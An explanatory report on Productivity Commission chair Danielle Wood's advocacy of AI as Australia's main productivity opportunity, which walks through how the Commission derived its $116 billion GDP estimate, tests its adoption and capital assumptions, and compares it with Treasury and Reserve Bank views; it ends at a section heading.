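# Danielle Wood's case for AI as Australia's main productivity opportunity, and the $116 billion estimate

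## Why Wood puts AI at the centre of Australia's productivity problem

Danielle Wood is an Australian economist who has chaired the Productivity Commission since late 2023. The Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy, and governments need not follow its advice. In August 2025 Wood told the National Press Club that data and digital technology, above all AI, were what would really lift the country's productivity. She cited a Commission estimate that AI could add $116 billion (in Australian dollars, like every sum below) to gross domestic product (GDP) over a decade. She has continued to make the case in speeches and interviews, with some changes of emphasis.

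Wood (2026) traced the Commission back to the Tariff Board of 1921 in *Purity, pragmatism, and plenty of grey*, a speech about how the Commission works. Parliament created it in its present form in 1998, under an Act that protects its independence. Ministers choose most of its questions, though it can start its own research. Its commissioners used to avoid publicity, and one told Wood they preferred to be on a plane when a report came out. In 2025, the Commission published 16 opinion pieces and drew 13,000 media mentions. Wood argues that this publicity does some of the explaining in advance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt a recommendation. Her remarks on AI are part of that advocacy and tend to be less guarded than the Commission's written reports.

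### What productivity measures, and how far it has slowed

In UNSW BusinessThink's *Danielle Wood on what Australia gets wrong about productivity*, Wood defines productivity as how much an economy can produce from a given amount of input. The most common measure is labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity (MFP), which many economists call total factor productivity, compares output with labour and capital combined. Capital includes equipment, buildings and software.

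Suppose a bakery produces $1,000 of value a day from 20 hours of work, or $50 an hour. The owner buys more ovens, increasing the bakery's equipment by 20%, and output rises to $1,100 from the same 20 hours. Labour productivity has risen by 10%, to $55 an hour. But if labour and capital each make up half of the bakery's costs, its combined input has also grown by 10% (half of 20%), so MFP is unchanged. If the owner had instead got the extra $100 by finding a better baking schedule for the old ovens, both measures would have risen by 10%. AI can raise output either by improving methods or by encouraging investment, so the Commission gives a separate estimate for each measure, 2.3% for MFP over ten years and about 4.3% for labour productivity.

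Wood usually quotes the labour productivity figure. When podcast host Joseph Walker asked her about this choice in *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia* in 2026, she said that people find labour productivity more intuitive and that it is published quarterly, while total factor productivity is published annually. She also expects much of AI's effect to show up in total factor productivity.

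Australia has done badly on both multifactor productivity (MFP) and labour productivity. Market-sector MFP rose by only 0.1% in 2023-24. In her Press Club address, *Growth mindset*, Wood (2025) said labour productivity had grown over the past decade at less than a quarter of its 60-year average rate. The long-run average is 1.6% a year, and Wood (2026) puts the recent rate at 0.3% in *Foundations for a flourishing Australia*. She says Australians born in the 1990s were the first who did not earn more than people born a decade earlier, and that a return to average growth would make one of them at least $14,000 a year better off by 2035.

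In the Press Club address, Wood listed three structural causes of Australia's productivity slowdown. Business investment has fallen by more than three percentage points as a share of the economy since the global financial crisis, so each worker has less equipment and new technology to work with. The economy has also become less dynamic, with fewer people switching jobs and fewer firms starting up. Finally, labour-intensive services have expanded, especially care, where the workforce has recently grown three times as fast as total employment. Measured output per hour is low in care, partly because the statistics don't capture improvements in quality. Wood also pointed to governments' reduced appetite for reform. Productivity growth has slowed in most rich countries too, and Australia's slowdown began well before the pandemic.

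That list of structural causes did not include weak gains from technology. By October 2025 the list had changed, and the Productivity Commission's *Driving productivity growth* (2025), a summary of a talk Wood gave in Perth, included "weaker technological advances". At an actuaries' conference in 2026, she cautioned that this picture reflects what economists can measure so far and that AI may still change it, according to the Actuaries Institute's *The reform agenda Australia needs*.

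The addition helps explain why she gives AI so much weight, since AI bears on several of the causes at once. It is a new technology, it gives firms something to invest in, and it reaches service work that earlier machines mostly did not affect. Services account for about 80% of Australian production and 90% of employment, according to the Productivity Commission's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Wood's favourite examples are humble: software that draws up rosters, and robots that clear dishes and push laundry carts in aged-care homes.

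More recent data complicate the diagnosis a little. Wood's deputy, Alex Robson, reported for the Commission in June that labour productivity had fallen by 0.6% in the March quarter and grown by just 0.3% over the year (*Productivity, regulation and reform*, 2026). By December, Westpac's *The Myth-Buster National Accounts* (2026) was calling weak productivity growth a myth and describing the current pace as "reasonable".

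After a long period of weakness, investment has picked up in at least one part of the economy. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026) attributes part of the quarter's growth to strong spending on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Private business investment was 14.2% higher than a year before, according to Xinhua's *Australia's GDP rises 0.3 pct in Q3* (2026), though much of the money went on imported equipment and GDP per person did not grow. But a new data centre does not make an accounting firm more productive until the firm changes how it works.

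### Where AI sits in the five inquiries

Wood's claim grew out of a request that the Commission received from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, on 13 December 2024. He asked for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of a productivity agenda the government had set out the year before. The inquiries were titled *Creating a more dynamic and resilient economy*, *Building a skilled and adaptable workforce*, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, *Delivering quality care more efficiently* and *Investing in cheaper, cleaner energy and the net zero transformation*. Chalmers wanted each inquiry to recommend reforms that governments could act on and, where possible, to quantify the benefits.

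AI belongs mainly to the third. The final report, the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), opens with a chapter on AI and another on AI and copyright; the remaining chapters cover access to data, privacy law and digital financial reporting. The other inquiries also discuss uses of AI, such as classroom tools in the skills inquiry. The Commission published an interim version in August 2025 and received more than 700 submissions in reply. Two commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, ran the inquiry and signed the final report on 10 December. The government released it on 19 December with the other four, which together contain 47 recommendations, according to the Productivity Commission's *Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025). Wood did not sign the data and digital report, but she has been its most prominent public advocate.

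### "This is it" and the "game of inches"

In a newspaper article published in July 2025, before the interim report came out, Wood put AI first among the subjects she meant to raise at a meeting the Treasurer had called on economic reform. She also noted that Australia was behind on some measures of AI adoption (Wood, 2025, *Five topics for the Productivity Roundtable*).

The Press Club address came on 18 August, the day before that meeting. Wood went through the five inquiries in turn. When she reached the third, on data and digital technology, she said that, of what would really make a difference to productivity in the coming years, "this is it". Her remark covered the whole field, but she went straight on to AI, which she described as potentially a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes production across most of the economy, as electricity, the internal combustion engine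 and the internet did. The Commission's early estimates suggested that AI was "likely" to add more than 4% to labour productivity over a decade. The corporate tax package, which she had presented minutes earlier as large enough to be worth pursuing, would add 0.4%.

Later in the same address, she called productivity "a game of inches". She said that no single policy reform could return growth to its average of 1.6% a year, and that governments would have to make many decisions, big and small, in favour of productivity.

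The two remarks are consistent, because the first concerns a technology and the second concerns what governments do. Most AI models are developed overseas, and the gains come when Australian firms use them. Governments can help or hinder that through tax, training and regulation, but they cannot produce the 4% gain by passing a law. Wood acknowledged in the address that governments "don't hold all the cards" and that technology and businesses' appetite for risk matter too.

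A gain of 4.3% over ten years comes to a little over 0.4% a year. Added to recent growth of 0.3%, it would bring the total to about 0.7%, still less than half of the long-run average. Even if the estimate came true in full, other improvements would have to close roughly two thirds of the shortfall, although AI could still be the largest single item on Wood's list.

Wood sometimes blurs the distinction between AI and the slow accumulation of government decisions. She uses the phrase "shift the dial" for AI and, a few minutes later, for the accumulated decisions.

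### Innovation and diffusion in 2026

At the Press Club, Wood said little about how quickly firms would adopt AI and nothing about whether it might speed up research. She discussed both repeatedly in 2026.

Her fullest statement is her long interview with Walker, recorded after the May budget. Walker put the odds that AI would matter at least as much as the internet at 90 to 95%, and the odds that it would match the Industrial Revolution at 20 to 40%. He took matching the Industrial Revolution to mean a lasting jump in the growth rate of total factor productivity, perhaps to three to five times its historical average. Wood thought this was a sensible way to set out the plausible outcomes but declined to give her own odds. She said the Commission's figure of about 4% belongs at the internet end of that range. The figure is based on the tasks that AI could help people do more efficiently, with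 cautious assumptions about the time saved on each. She called it "a conservative case" and "very achievable".

The larger outcome depends on AI changing the process of innovation, so that people find new products and methods faster. Wood saw "a real chance" of that, but said the Commission had not modelled it. The case for the larger outcome therefore relies on reasoning about how AI could speed up innovation, without an Australian estimate to support it.

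She drew the distinction more sharply in a conversation with the economist Richard Holden, covered in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why fixing Australia’s productivity problem is a ‘game of inches’*. She said the 4.3% is "more of the level-shift variety". If AI only lets people do their present tasks faster, output could end up 4.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Once every firm has made the change, growth would return to its old rate and the economy would stay 4.3% ahead. If AI also speeds up discovery, which Wood called "the big unknown", the growth rate itself would rise and the lead would widen each year.

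The Productivity Commission had raised the same possibility in its final report, citing AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes in minutes, a task that once took researchers months or years. It added that nobody can yet tell how much AI will speed up science, and that the effect of faster science on economic growth is even less certain.

Wood is more definite about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms and the changes in working practice that make it worthwhile. She told Walker that it is "the main game" for Australia. Only about 1 to 2% of the country's innovation is new to the world, and nearly all the rest comes from adopting what others have invented. Her model is the agricultural extension service. For about a century, government advisers have told farmers about crop varieties and pest control, and reported farmers' problems back to researchers. She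 suggested that small and medium-sized businesses might benefit from something similar for AI, because they have less management capacity than large ones.

She expects AI to spread faster than electricity or the internet did but more slowly than many technologists believe, with the full effect taking "years to decades". Earlier general-purpose technologies took that long because firms had to redesign their work around them. The precedents she cited in her Australia Oration in June 2026 support this. She said steam accounted for about a third of British productivity growth in the 40 years to 1910, a period that began roughly a century after James Watt patented his engine. Information technology supplied about half of American productivity growth in the 30 years to 2005. She did not mention Australia's smaller gain from information technology, which the Commission itself put at no more than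 0.3 percentage points of annual economic growth in the late 1990s.

Wood told Walker that about 60% of Australian businesses say they use AI in some form, though many use it superficially. The Commission's final report cites an estimate that 68% had already adopted AI by March 2023. Adoption can hardly have fallen since then, so the two surveys must have counted different things. Wood focuses on how deeply firms use AI. In an interview with CommBank's chief economist for the bank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (2026), she contrasted "shallow" adoption, such as writing better emails and taking minutes, with rebuilding a firm's processes and products around the technology. Australia trails the United States and Britain even in shallow adoption.

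Wood's own staff at the Commission use AI for research, coding and summarising submissions. She told Walker that a far more capable model would make those tasks only "a little bit better and a little bit faster". Transforming the Commission's work would mean having AI run an inquiry from the first question to the final recommendations, and she remarked that she and her colleagues would then no longer be needed.

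This timetable is a little hard to reconcile with a ten-year estimate. The two could be reconciled if the 4% came from doing existing tasks faster and the decades were the time needed to reorganise whole firms. But Wood also says the gains have not yet appeared because AI use is superficial, which suggests that even the modest 4% requires a good deal of reorganisation within the decade.

The estimate has not changed since August 2025, and AI is still at the top of Wood's list. She said on the CommBank podcast that "not much else" would deliver a gain of that size. Her wording has become less certain, though. At the Press Club she said AI was "likely" to add more than 4%, but by June 2026 she said it "could" add 4%, even though she had begun calling the figure conservative. She also now puts more of the responsibility on business. In 2025 she mainly warned governments against regulating the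 opportunity away, whereas in the Oration she asked for firms "willing to take a swing". She was more cautious when speaking to Holden than when she said "this is it". She told Holden that gains of 0.1% of GDP "here and there" from steady reform are what will ultimately make the difference, "hopefully, alongside" the benefits of AI.

### The Commission's earlier reluctance to name a figure

In May 2024, fifteen months before the Press Club address and with Wood already its chair, the Productivity Commission declined to give its own estimate of AI's likely contribution. Its submission to the Senate called that contribution "sizeable" but said that a robust forward-looking estimate was difficult to make because patterns of uptake were still forming and the technology kept changing. To illustrate the pace of change, the Commission cited a McKinsey study in which the share of Australians' working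 time that existing technology could automate rose from 44% in 2019 to 62% in 2023.

The submission quoted an outside forecast by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that generative AI could add up to $115 billion by 2030. That figure's closeness to the later $116 billion estimate means little, because it was an upper bound, covered only generative AI and applied to a shorter period.

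Both of the Commission's difficulties remained in 2025. Its final report still cited "considerable uncertainty", and the studies it had reviewed estimated ten-year gains in multifactor productivity ranging from 0.5% to 13%. After examining the assumptions behind those studies, the Commission now considered a gain above 2.3% likely. Wood did not mention the range in her Press Club address.

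## How the Commission arrived at $116 billion

The 2.3% and $116 billion figures come from a calculation of about five pages in an appendix to the data and digital inquiry's final report. The Productivity Commission took an existing estimate for the United States, changed two of the assumptions and put in Australian data on income and GDP, rather than building a model of the Australian economy. The arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to redo on a pocket calculator.

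The formula is Hulten's theorem, a standard result in productivity economics. The gain to the whole economy equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the gain in that share. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 5% of an economy and new software makes it 20% more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 1%. The theorem covers only this direct effect, not the later effects of workers changing jobs, prices adjusting and firms thinking of new things to sell.

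### The American starting point

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate what AI would do for American productivity over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a well-known sceptic of large forecasts, and his answer was a rise in MFP of only 0.53%. The Commission sets out his working like this:

- 20% of tasks exposed × 23% adoption = 4.6% of economic activity
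- 4.6% of activity × 11.5% gain = 0.53%

The 20% is task exposure, the share of work that AI could in principle affect. It draws on Eloundou and colleagues' study of the tasks that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and computer vision (software that interprets images) could speed up.

Automating a task that AI could do may not be profitable. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that American firms could profitably automate 23% of computer vision tasks, measured by the pay attached to them, at 2022 computing prices and with each firm paying for its own system. Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, puts the firm-level share lower, at about 11%, though it rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy.

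Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace the 11.5% to two studies of people at work. One found that customer service staff became 14% more productive in their first month with an AI assistant, and the other found a gain of 40% among professionals using ChatGPT. The midpoint is 27%, which Acemoglu treated as a saving in labour. He expected AI to help less with difficult tasks, so he kept the 27% for the 72.6% of exposed tasks he classed as easy and assumed 7% for the rest, which gives an average of 21.5%. Because he assumed that AI saves wages but not equipment or buildings, he multiplied the 21.5% by labour's share of income in the affected industries, 53.5%, and got 11.5%.

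### Raising adoption from 23% to 70%

The Commission kept the 20% exposure and the 21.5% labour saving but dropped the 23%, which reflects what was profitable at 2022 prices and is of little use for predicting the next ten years. Computing is getting cheaper, and most firms will buy or rent AI tools built by others. The Commission also doubted that computer vision was a good guide to language models, since one chatbot can help with many tasks, while a vision system usually does one.

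It therefore split adoption into two kinds. For tools that a firm has built for its own use, it took a figure of 50% from Aghion and Bunel. They had started from a chart in which Svanberg and colleagues projected how the profitable share would grow if costs fell by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Another study had found that the cost of computing was falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the chart gives roughly 50% after ten years. (At 50% a year it gives about 80%.)

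The Commission used 90% for prebuilt tools. Svanberg and colleagues had found that 88% of the tasks would be profitable to automate if a single system could serve the entire United States, because so many users would share the cost of building it. That was at 2022 prices, so the Commission regarded 90% as cautious. It assumed that adoption would be split evenly between the two kinds of tools. The average of 50% and 90% is 70%, and 70% of the exposed 20% is 14% of economic activity, about three times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

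The even split is the weakest part of this calculation. The Commission cites no evidence for it, yet the split determines where the adoption rate falls between 50% and 90%. Both of those figures also come from computer vision, which the Commission had just said might be a poor comparison.

Its supporting argument about language models is better. A premium chatbot subscription costs about $40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth $150 a month, so the subscription pays for itself once the worker becomes about 0.27% more productive. This calculation leaves out the cost of training staff, checking the output and reorganising the work, which could easily be more than $40.

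### Counting savings on capital as well as labour

The Commission's other change was to treat AI as saving capital as well as labour. In its example of a technology that saves only labour, eight factory workers can now do what ten did, but the firm still needs the whole factory, so only the wage bill falls. The Commission compares this with a firm that has ten programmers, ten laptops and an office. If a language model lets eight programmers do the same work, the firm also needs only eight laptops and 80% of the office, so the saving applies to all its costs.

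The Commission thinks the programmers are the more typical case for AI, but it again settled on half and half, which it called a "conservative middle-ground". In the half that saves only labour, the gain is the 21.5% saving multiplied by Australia's labour share of 53%, or 11.4%. In the other half it is the full 21.5%:

- (½ × 53% × 21.5%) + (½ × 21.5%) = 16.4%

The Commission took the idea that AI's gains are not purely labour-saving from Filippucci and colleagues, but chose the proportion itself. The 53% is the labour share for the whole Australian economy. The Commission notes that it would ideally cover only the occupations AI affects, though Acemoglu's American figure, which does, is almost the same.

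### From productivity to dollars

The rest is short:

- 14% of activity × 16.4% gain = 2.3% MFP
- 2.3% ÷ 0.53 = 4.3% labour productivity
- 4.3% × GDP of $2.67 trillion = $116 billion

(The last line works exactly with the unrounded 4.34%.)

The division in the second line nearly doubles the result. If hours worked stay the same, output grows by the MFP gain plus capital's share of income (0.47) times the growth in capital. When AI makes offices and equipment more productive, firms have a reason to buy more of them. Following Acemoglu's approximation, the Commission assumes that capital grows at the same rate as output. Output then grows by 4.3%, of which 2.3 percentage points come directly from AI and about 2 points from the extra capital.

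If firms added no capital, output would rise by only 2.3%, or about $61 billion. So nearly half of the $116 billion depends on AI leading firms to invest more, and Australian business investment has been weak for years. The Commission's assumption that firms will do so is a normal one in economics over a long enough period. But ten years may not be long enough, because much of the AI adoption would come late in the decade and the investment would follow it.

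### A yearly gain that reads like a ten-year total

The $116 billion is a level effect, the lasting shift in output that Wood described to Richard Holden. It equals 4.3% of Australia's GDP in 2023-24, in that year's prices, and Australia would gain it every year from the end of the decade. The actual dollar amount would be larger because the economy would have grown by then.

The $116 billion is an annual figure, although the summary box in the final report describes it as extra GDP "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total. The appendix is clearer about a different estimate, for reforms to the use of data. There the Commission multiplied the same $2.67 trillion by 0.5% and described the result as "$13 billion annually". It calculated the AI figure the same way, so thatFigure is also per year.

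Wood introduced a different ambiguity at the Press Club when she said the $116 billion was equivalent to raising each Australian's income by $4,300 "a year over that period". The gain would start near zero and reach $4,300 a year only at the end of the decade, but "over that period" suggests that people would have the full amount every year, or $43,000 each in total. The $4,300 is also output per person, which is not the same as personal income.

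The $116 billion is the gain in the tenth year, but Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) called it a "cumulative GDP impact" over ten years in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, the response to the interim report by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Seven pages later they correctly described the $4,300 per person as the benefit in ten years' time, which is inconsistent with their reading of the $116 billion. The misreading makes the estimate look far smaller than it is. If the gain grew by an equal amount each year, from $11.6 billion in the first year to $116 billion in the tenth, the ten-year sum would be about $640 billion. For the sum to be only $116 billion, the gain in the tenth year would have to be about $21 billion, or 0.8% of GDP.

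The $640 billion is an illustration, because the Commission did not estimate how quickly the gains would arrive. If most firms changed how they work only in the last few years of the decade, the total would be much lower, but the level reached by the end of the decade would be the same.

### Which assumptions matter most

The Commission's formula is mostly multiplication, so it is easy to test one input at a time. The table does this using the Commission's GDP figure. Except for the first row, the results are calculated from the formula and were not published by the Commission.

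| Inputs | MFP gain | Labour productivity gain | Yearly gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's own | 2.3% | 4.3% | $116 billion |
| Adoption of 23%, as in Acemoglu | 0.8% | 1.4% | $38 billion |
| Adoption of 50% (all tools custom-built) | 1.6% | 3.1% | $83 billion |
| Adoption of 90% (all tools prebuilt) | 3.0% | 5.6% | $149 billion |
| AI saves only labour | 1.6% | 3.0% | $80 billion |
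| AI always saves capital too | 3.0% | 5.7% | $152 billion |
| No extra investment | 2.3% | 2.3% | $61 billion |
| Task exposure of 60% | 6.9% | 13.0% | $348 billion |

Of the Commission's two changes to Acemoglu's assumptions, the higher adoption rate matters much more. With both of his original assumptions, the formula gives about $26 billion. Counting capital savings alone raises that to $38 billion, whereas raising adoption to 70% alone raises it to $80 billion. The $116 billion therefore depends heavily on the claim that, within ten years, firms will use AI for 70% of the tasks it could help with. The evidence for the 70% is about whether adoption would be profitable, and the Commission assumes from this that adoption will happen.

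The Commission did not change the exposure figure, which could matter even more. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that put exposure at around 19 or 20%, and one by Pizzinelli and colleagues that puts it at about 60% in the United States. Pizzinelli and colleagues started from the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel used the 60% figure in their main scenario, and using it in the Commission's formula would triple the result. The Commission kept exposure at 20%, the low end of the range, although it chose an adoption figure well above the low end.

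### The other studies, and the word "likely"

The Commission compared its result with seven published studies, converting their estimates to ten-year gains where necessary. Four of them multiply a share of activity by a gain, as the Commission did. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.53% is the lowest, followed by 2.9% for the European Union (Bergeaud), 5.7% for Canada (Filippucci and colleagues) and 6.8% for the United States (Aghion and Bunel). A fifth task-based study, by Misch and colleagues, estimated 1.1% for the European Union, but over five years. The other two estimate gains in labour productivity of 3 to 7% (Chui and colleagues) and 15% (Briggs and Kodnani). The Commission warns that the equivalent gains in MFP may be only half to two thirds as large.

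The 13% at the top of the Commission's range comes from Aghion and Bunel, who estimated the gains if AI repeated earlier technology booms. Electricity raised European productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and information technology raised American productivity growth by 0.8 points a year from the mid-1990s. Over ten years, gains of that size would raise productivity by 8 to 13%. The Commission lists this as MFP, but Aghion and Bunel's growth rates are for labour productivity. By the Commission's own conversion, a 13% gain in labour productivity is about a 7% gain in MFP, close to the highest task-based estimate. The top of the "0.5% to 13%" range is therefore probably too high.

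From these studies the Commission judged that a gain of at least 2.3% was likely, though it did not calculate a probability. It set aside Acemoglu's estimate as too pessimistic, and Misch and colleagues' because it relies on the same 23% adoption rate, and it noted that most of the others were well above 2.3%. This is reasonable, but the remaining studies are not independent of each other or of the Commission. Several use the same formula, and the Commission used a 50% figure from Aghion and Bunel to work out its own adoption rate. Some of the studies' ranges also extend below 2.3%. Bergeaud's starts at 1.3% and Aghion and Bunel's at 0.7%.

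As a check, it cited a 2024 American survey by Bick and colleagues, which suggested that AI was already saving workers 1.4% of their hours. The closest equivalent in the Commission's calculation is 3%, which is 14% of activity multiplied by a 21.5% labour saving. If the survey was right and American experience carries over to Australia, nearly half of the assumed labour saving had arrived before the decade began. How much extra output that produces depends on what people do with the time.

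The Commission called the step from MFP to dollars a "back of the envelope" estimate and noted that weak competition among AI suppliers, slow uptake or workers moving into less productive industries could shrink the gains. The gains could also be larger, because cheaper inputs could benefit the firms that buy them, and AI could create kinds of work that a calculation based on today's tasks cannot include. Some of the benefit might never appear in GDP, because official statistics tend to miss quality improvements and free products.

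The Productivity Commission's interim report of August 2025 and its final report use the same equations, inputs and table of studies, and both give $116 billion. In December the Commission stated that the figure was in 2023-24 prices, which the earlier summary had not, and changed the gain per person from $4,300 to $4,400. (Dividing $116 billion by Australia's 2024 population of 27.2 million gives a little under $4,300.) It also added a low case, in which AI would raise MFP by only 0.5%, the bottom of the published range, and GDP would be about $26 billion higher.

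## Is the estimated gain too large or too small?

Wood and Julie Abramson, one of the two commissioners who ran the data and digital inquiry, have both called the $116 billion estimate conservative. The Commission's assumptions about the technology are conservative, because it took its time savings from studies of early AI tools and left out any effect on scientific research. But the full $116 billion also depends on a much more optimistic assumption, that by the mid-2030s Australian firms will use AI for 70% of the tasks it can help with, though most use it very little today.

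### How much AI Australian firms use

The Treasury reviewed the evidence in a paper for Jim Chalmers before the 2026 Intergenerational Report, which looks 40 years into the future. The paper's main finding on adoption, quoted in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan, 2026), is that two thirds of Australian businesses report using AI in some form, but fewer than 10% describe their use as significant.

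The second number may overstate how widely Australian businesses use AI. A news agency story, Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), attributes it to late-2025 data from the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank. The data probably came from the survey in the RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), which covered just over 100 medium and large firms. If so, the number leaves out small businesses, which use AI less.

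Official data in EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* show that nearly 35% of large businesses used AI in 2024-25, against about 11% of small and micro businesses. The government's National AI Centre puts the figure for small and medium-sized firms much higher, at 43%, according to Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*. But the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia, a lobby group, found that only 14% had built AI into their operations or services in a meaningful way. Estimates of how many firms have tried AI vary widely, but the two that measure how deeply firms use it are both close to one in ten.

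These numbers can't be compared directly with the Commission's 70%, which is a share of tasks, not firms. As a rough illustration, suppose that all firms are the same size, that a tenth of them use AI for every suitable task, and that another 57% use it for one suitable task in ten. AI would then be handling about 16% of the suitable work. Going from 16% to 70% in a decade is possible, but it is not a cautious assumption.

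The Commission assumes in its estimate that firms will adopt every profitable use of AI. Treasury is less sure that they will. Its paper says the gains depend on firms investing in new processes, business models, management practices and skills, according to Information Age's *Treasurer* (2026). The paper also lists the risk that AI's output will remain more expensive to check than to generate.

If firms used AI for 35% of suitable tasks, half the share the Commission assumes, its formula would give $58 billion. If they also delayed the extra investment in equipment and buildings until after the decade, the result would be about $31 billion. That is close to the Commission's low case of $26 billion, without assuming that AI can do any less.

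### The Reserve Bank's comparison with electricity

In a speech on 9 November 2026, Sarah Hunter, the RBA's assistant governor for economics, said there was limited evidence so far that AI had raised productivity across the economy. She compared AI with electricity, whose biggest gains took decades to arrive. The business columnist Lee Robson explains why electricity was so slow in *How to use the RBA’s predictions to get ahead of the curve*. Most American factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The biggest gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took decades more to reach half.

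On that precedent, 70% in ten years would be extraordinarily fast. But AI will very likely spread faster than electric motors did, because an accounting firm can start using a chatbot this afternoon, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild a plant. Lee Robson also points out that a business of 15 people can redesign a procedure on a whiteboard. It is less clear whether the reorganisation needed to make AI productive can speed up as much as its adoption.

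The RBA expects productivity to follow a J-curve, in which measured productivity stays flat or dips while firms spend time and money reorganising, and the gains show up later. Weak productivity in 2026 is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side, because it would be expected whether large gains were a few years off or never coming.

Australia's recent productivity figures are weak. The Nightly (2026) reported that the RBA cut its forecast during 2026 and expected labour productivity to fall by 0.5% over the rest of the year. Productivity growth looks stronger in the United States. Lee Robson cites the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who put it at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and argued that the country was entering a "harvest phase". This shows that productivity growth can still speed up in a rich economy, though a single good year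 can have many causes.

Jobs data are even weaker evidence of the size of the gain. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quotes Hunter's finding that AI had not yet affected headcount at most of the firms the RBA talks to, and that they did not expect it to over the next year. But a firm whose staff work faster can take on more work instead of cutting jobs, which would raise productivity without changing headcount. Major (2026) cautions in *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, an RBA staff note, that measures of exposure record which tasks AI could affect, not whether firms have adopted it or changed their hiring. This caution applies equally to the Commission's estimate.

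### Cheaper and more capable models

One argument that $116 billion is too low is that the evidence behind it is old. The Commission's average labour saving of 21.5% comes from studies of people working with early chatbots and assistants, which mostly helped with one step at a time. In *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (2026), an opinion piece in The Australian Financial Review, Chalmers contrasts the chatbots of 2022 with today's "agentic" models, which can work through problems with hundreds of steps. An early chatbot might draft a letter for a clerk to correct and send, whereas an agent can look up the file, write the letter, update the records and leave the clerk to check the result. Studies of the earlier tools can't measure how much time agents save.

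The estimate rises in proportion to the saving. One of the two studies behind the 21.5% found a gain of 40% with an early version of ChatGPT. If 40% became the average saving across all the tasks where firms use AI, the Commission's formula would give about $216 billion.

Newer Australian evidence is thin. In a January 2026 survey by EY, a professional services firm, 82% of chief executives said their AI projects had brought stronger revenue growth and efficiency than they expected, but chief executives are not neutral judges of projects they approved. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, says other early adopters found that AI cost more than it was worth once suppliers stopped subsidising the price.

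Cost is the other input that looks out of date. The Commission relied on a finding that the cost of computing falls by about 22% a year. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling much faster, about 13-fold a year.

At 22% a year, costs fall about 12-fold in ten years. By Epoch AI's measure, they fall by more than that in one.

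Both findings can be right, because they track different prices. The 22% is the fall in the price of a fixed amount of computation, which gets cheaper as chips improve. Epoch AI tracks the price of an answer of a given quality, which also falls when developers find ways to get the same answer from a smaller model or with less computation. A firm deciding whether to automate a task cares about the price of the answer.

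Even so, cheaper answers alone can't raise the estimate very far. If firms used AI for every task it suits, the Commission's formula would give $166 billion, 43% more than its own result. To go well beyond that, AI would have to save more time on each task or become useful for more than the 20% of work that the Commission counted. Models have clearly become more capable since researchers estimated that 20%, so it is probably too low. It is difficult to say by how much, because the alternative figure of 60% comes from a different method, not from newer technology.

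### Treasury's wider range

The Commission's formula also leaves out faster science and invention, which Wood regards as the big unknown. Treasury has put some numbers on that possibility. Its central assumption is that Australian labour productivity will grow by 1.2% a year in the long run. In its "plausible" upside scenario, AI speeds up innovation overseas, the results spread to Australia, and growth rises to between 1.5% and 2%. In its "realistic" downside scenario, AI disappoints, other problems hold the economy back, and growth stays at its current underlying rate of 0.5% to 0.8%.

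AI accounts for a modest part of Treasury's central assumption of 1.2% growth a year. Grattan quotes Treasury's statement that the Commission's estimates imply AI will generate "some, but not all" of the 1.2%. This is consistent with the Commission's estimated gain of about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is roughly a third of 1.2. Adding that gain to the current underlying rate would bring growth to between 0.9% and 1.2%, so even the full gain would reach Treasury's assumption only if the underlying rate were at the top of its range. The Michael West Media story that AI itself would add 1.2% a year by 2030 contradicts Treasury's statement.

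Under Treasury's upside scenario, productivity would grow by 1.5 to 2% a year instead of 1.2%. Over a decade, that would make output per hour about 3 to 8% higher. If all of that difference came from AI, on top of the Commission's 4.3%, AI's total contribution would be around 7 to 13%, or roughly $200 billion to $340 billion a year in today's economy. This conversion is rough, and Treasury's upside describes the long run, so the faster growth might not begin within the next ten years. Even so, the government's own economists consider a gain two or three times as large as the Commission's to be plausible.

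The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to global growth in the medium term, according to Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity*. That upper limit is about twice the yearly gain implied by the Commission's figure, though it applies to the whole world.

### Why similar totals are not independent support

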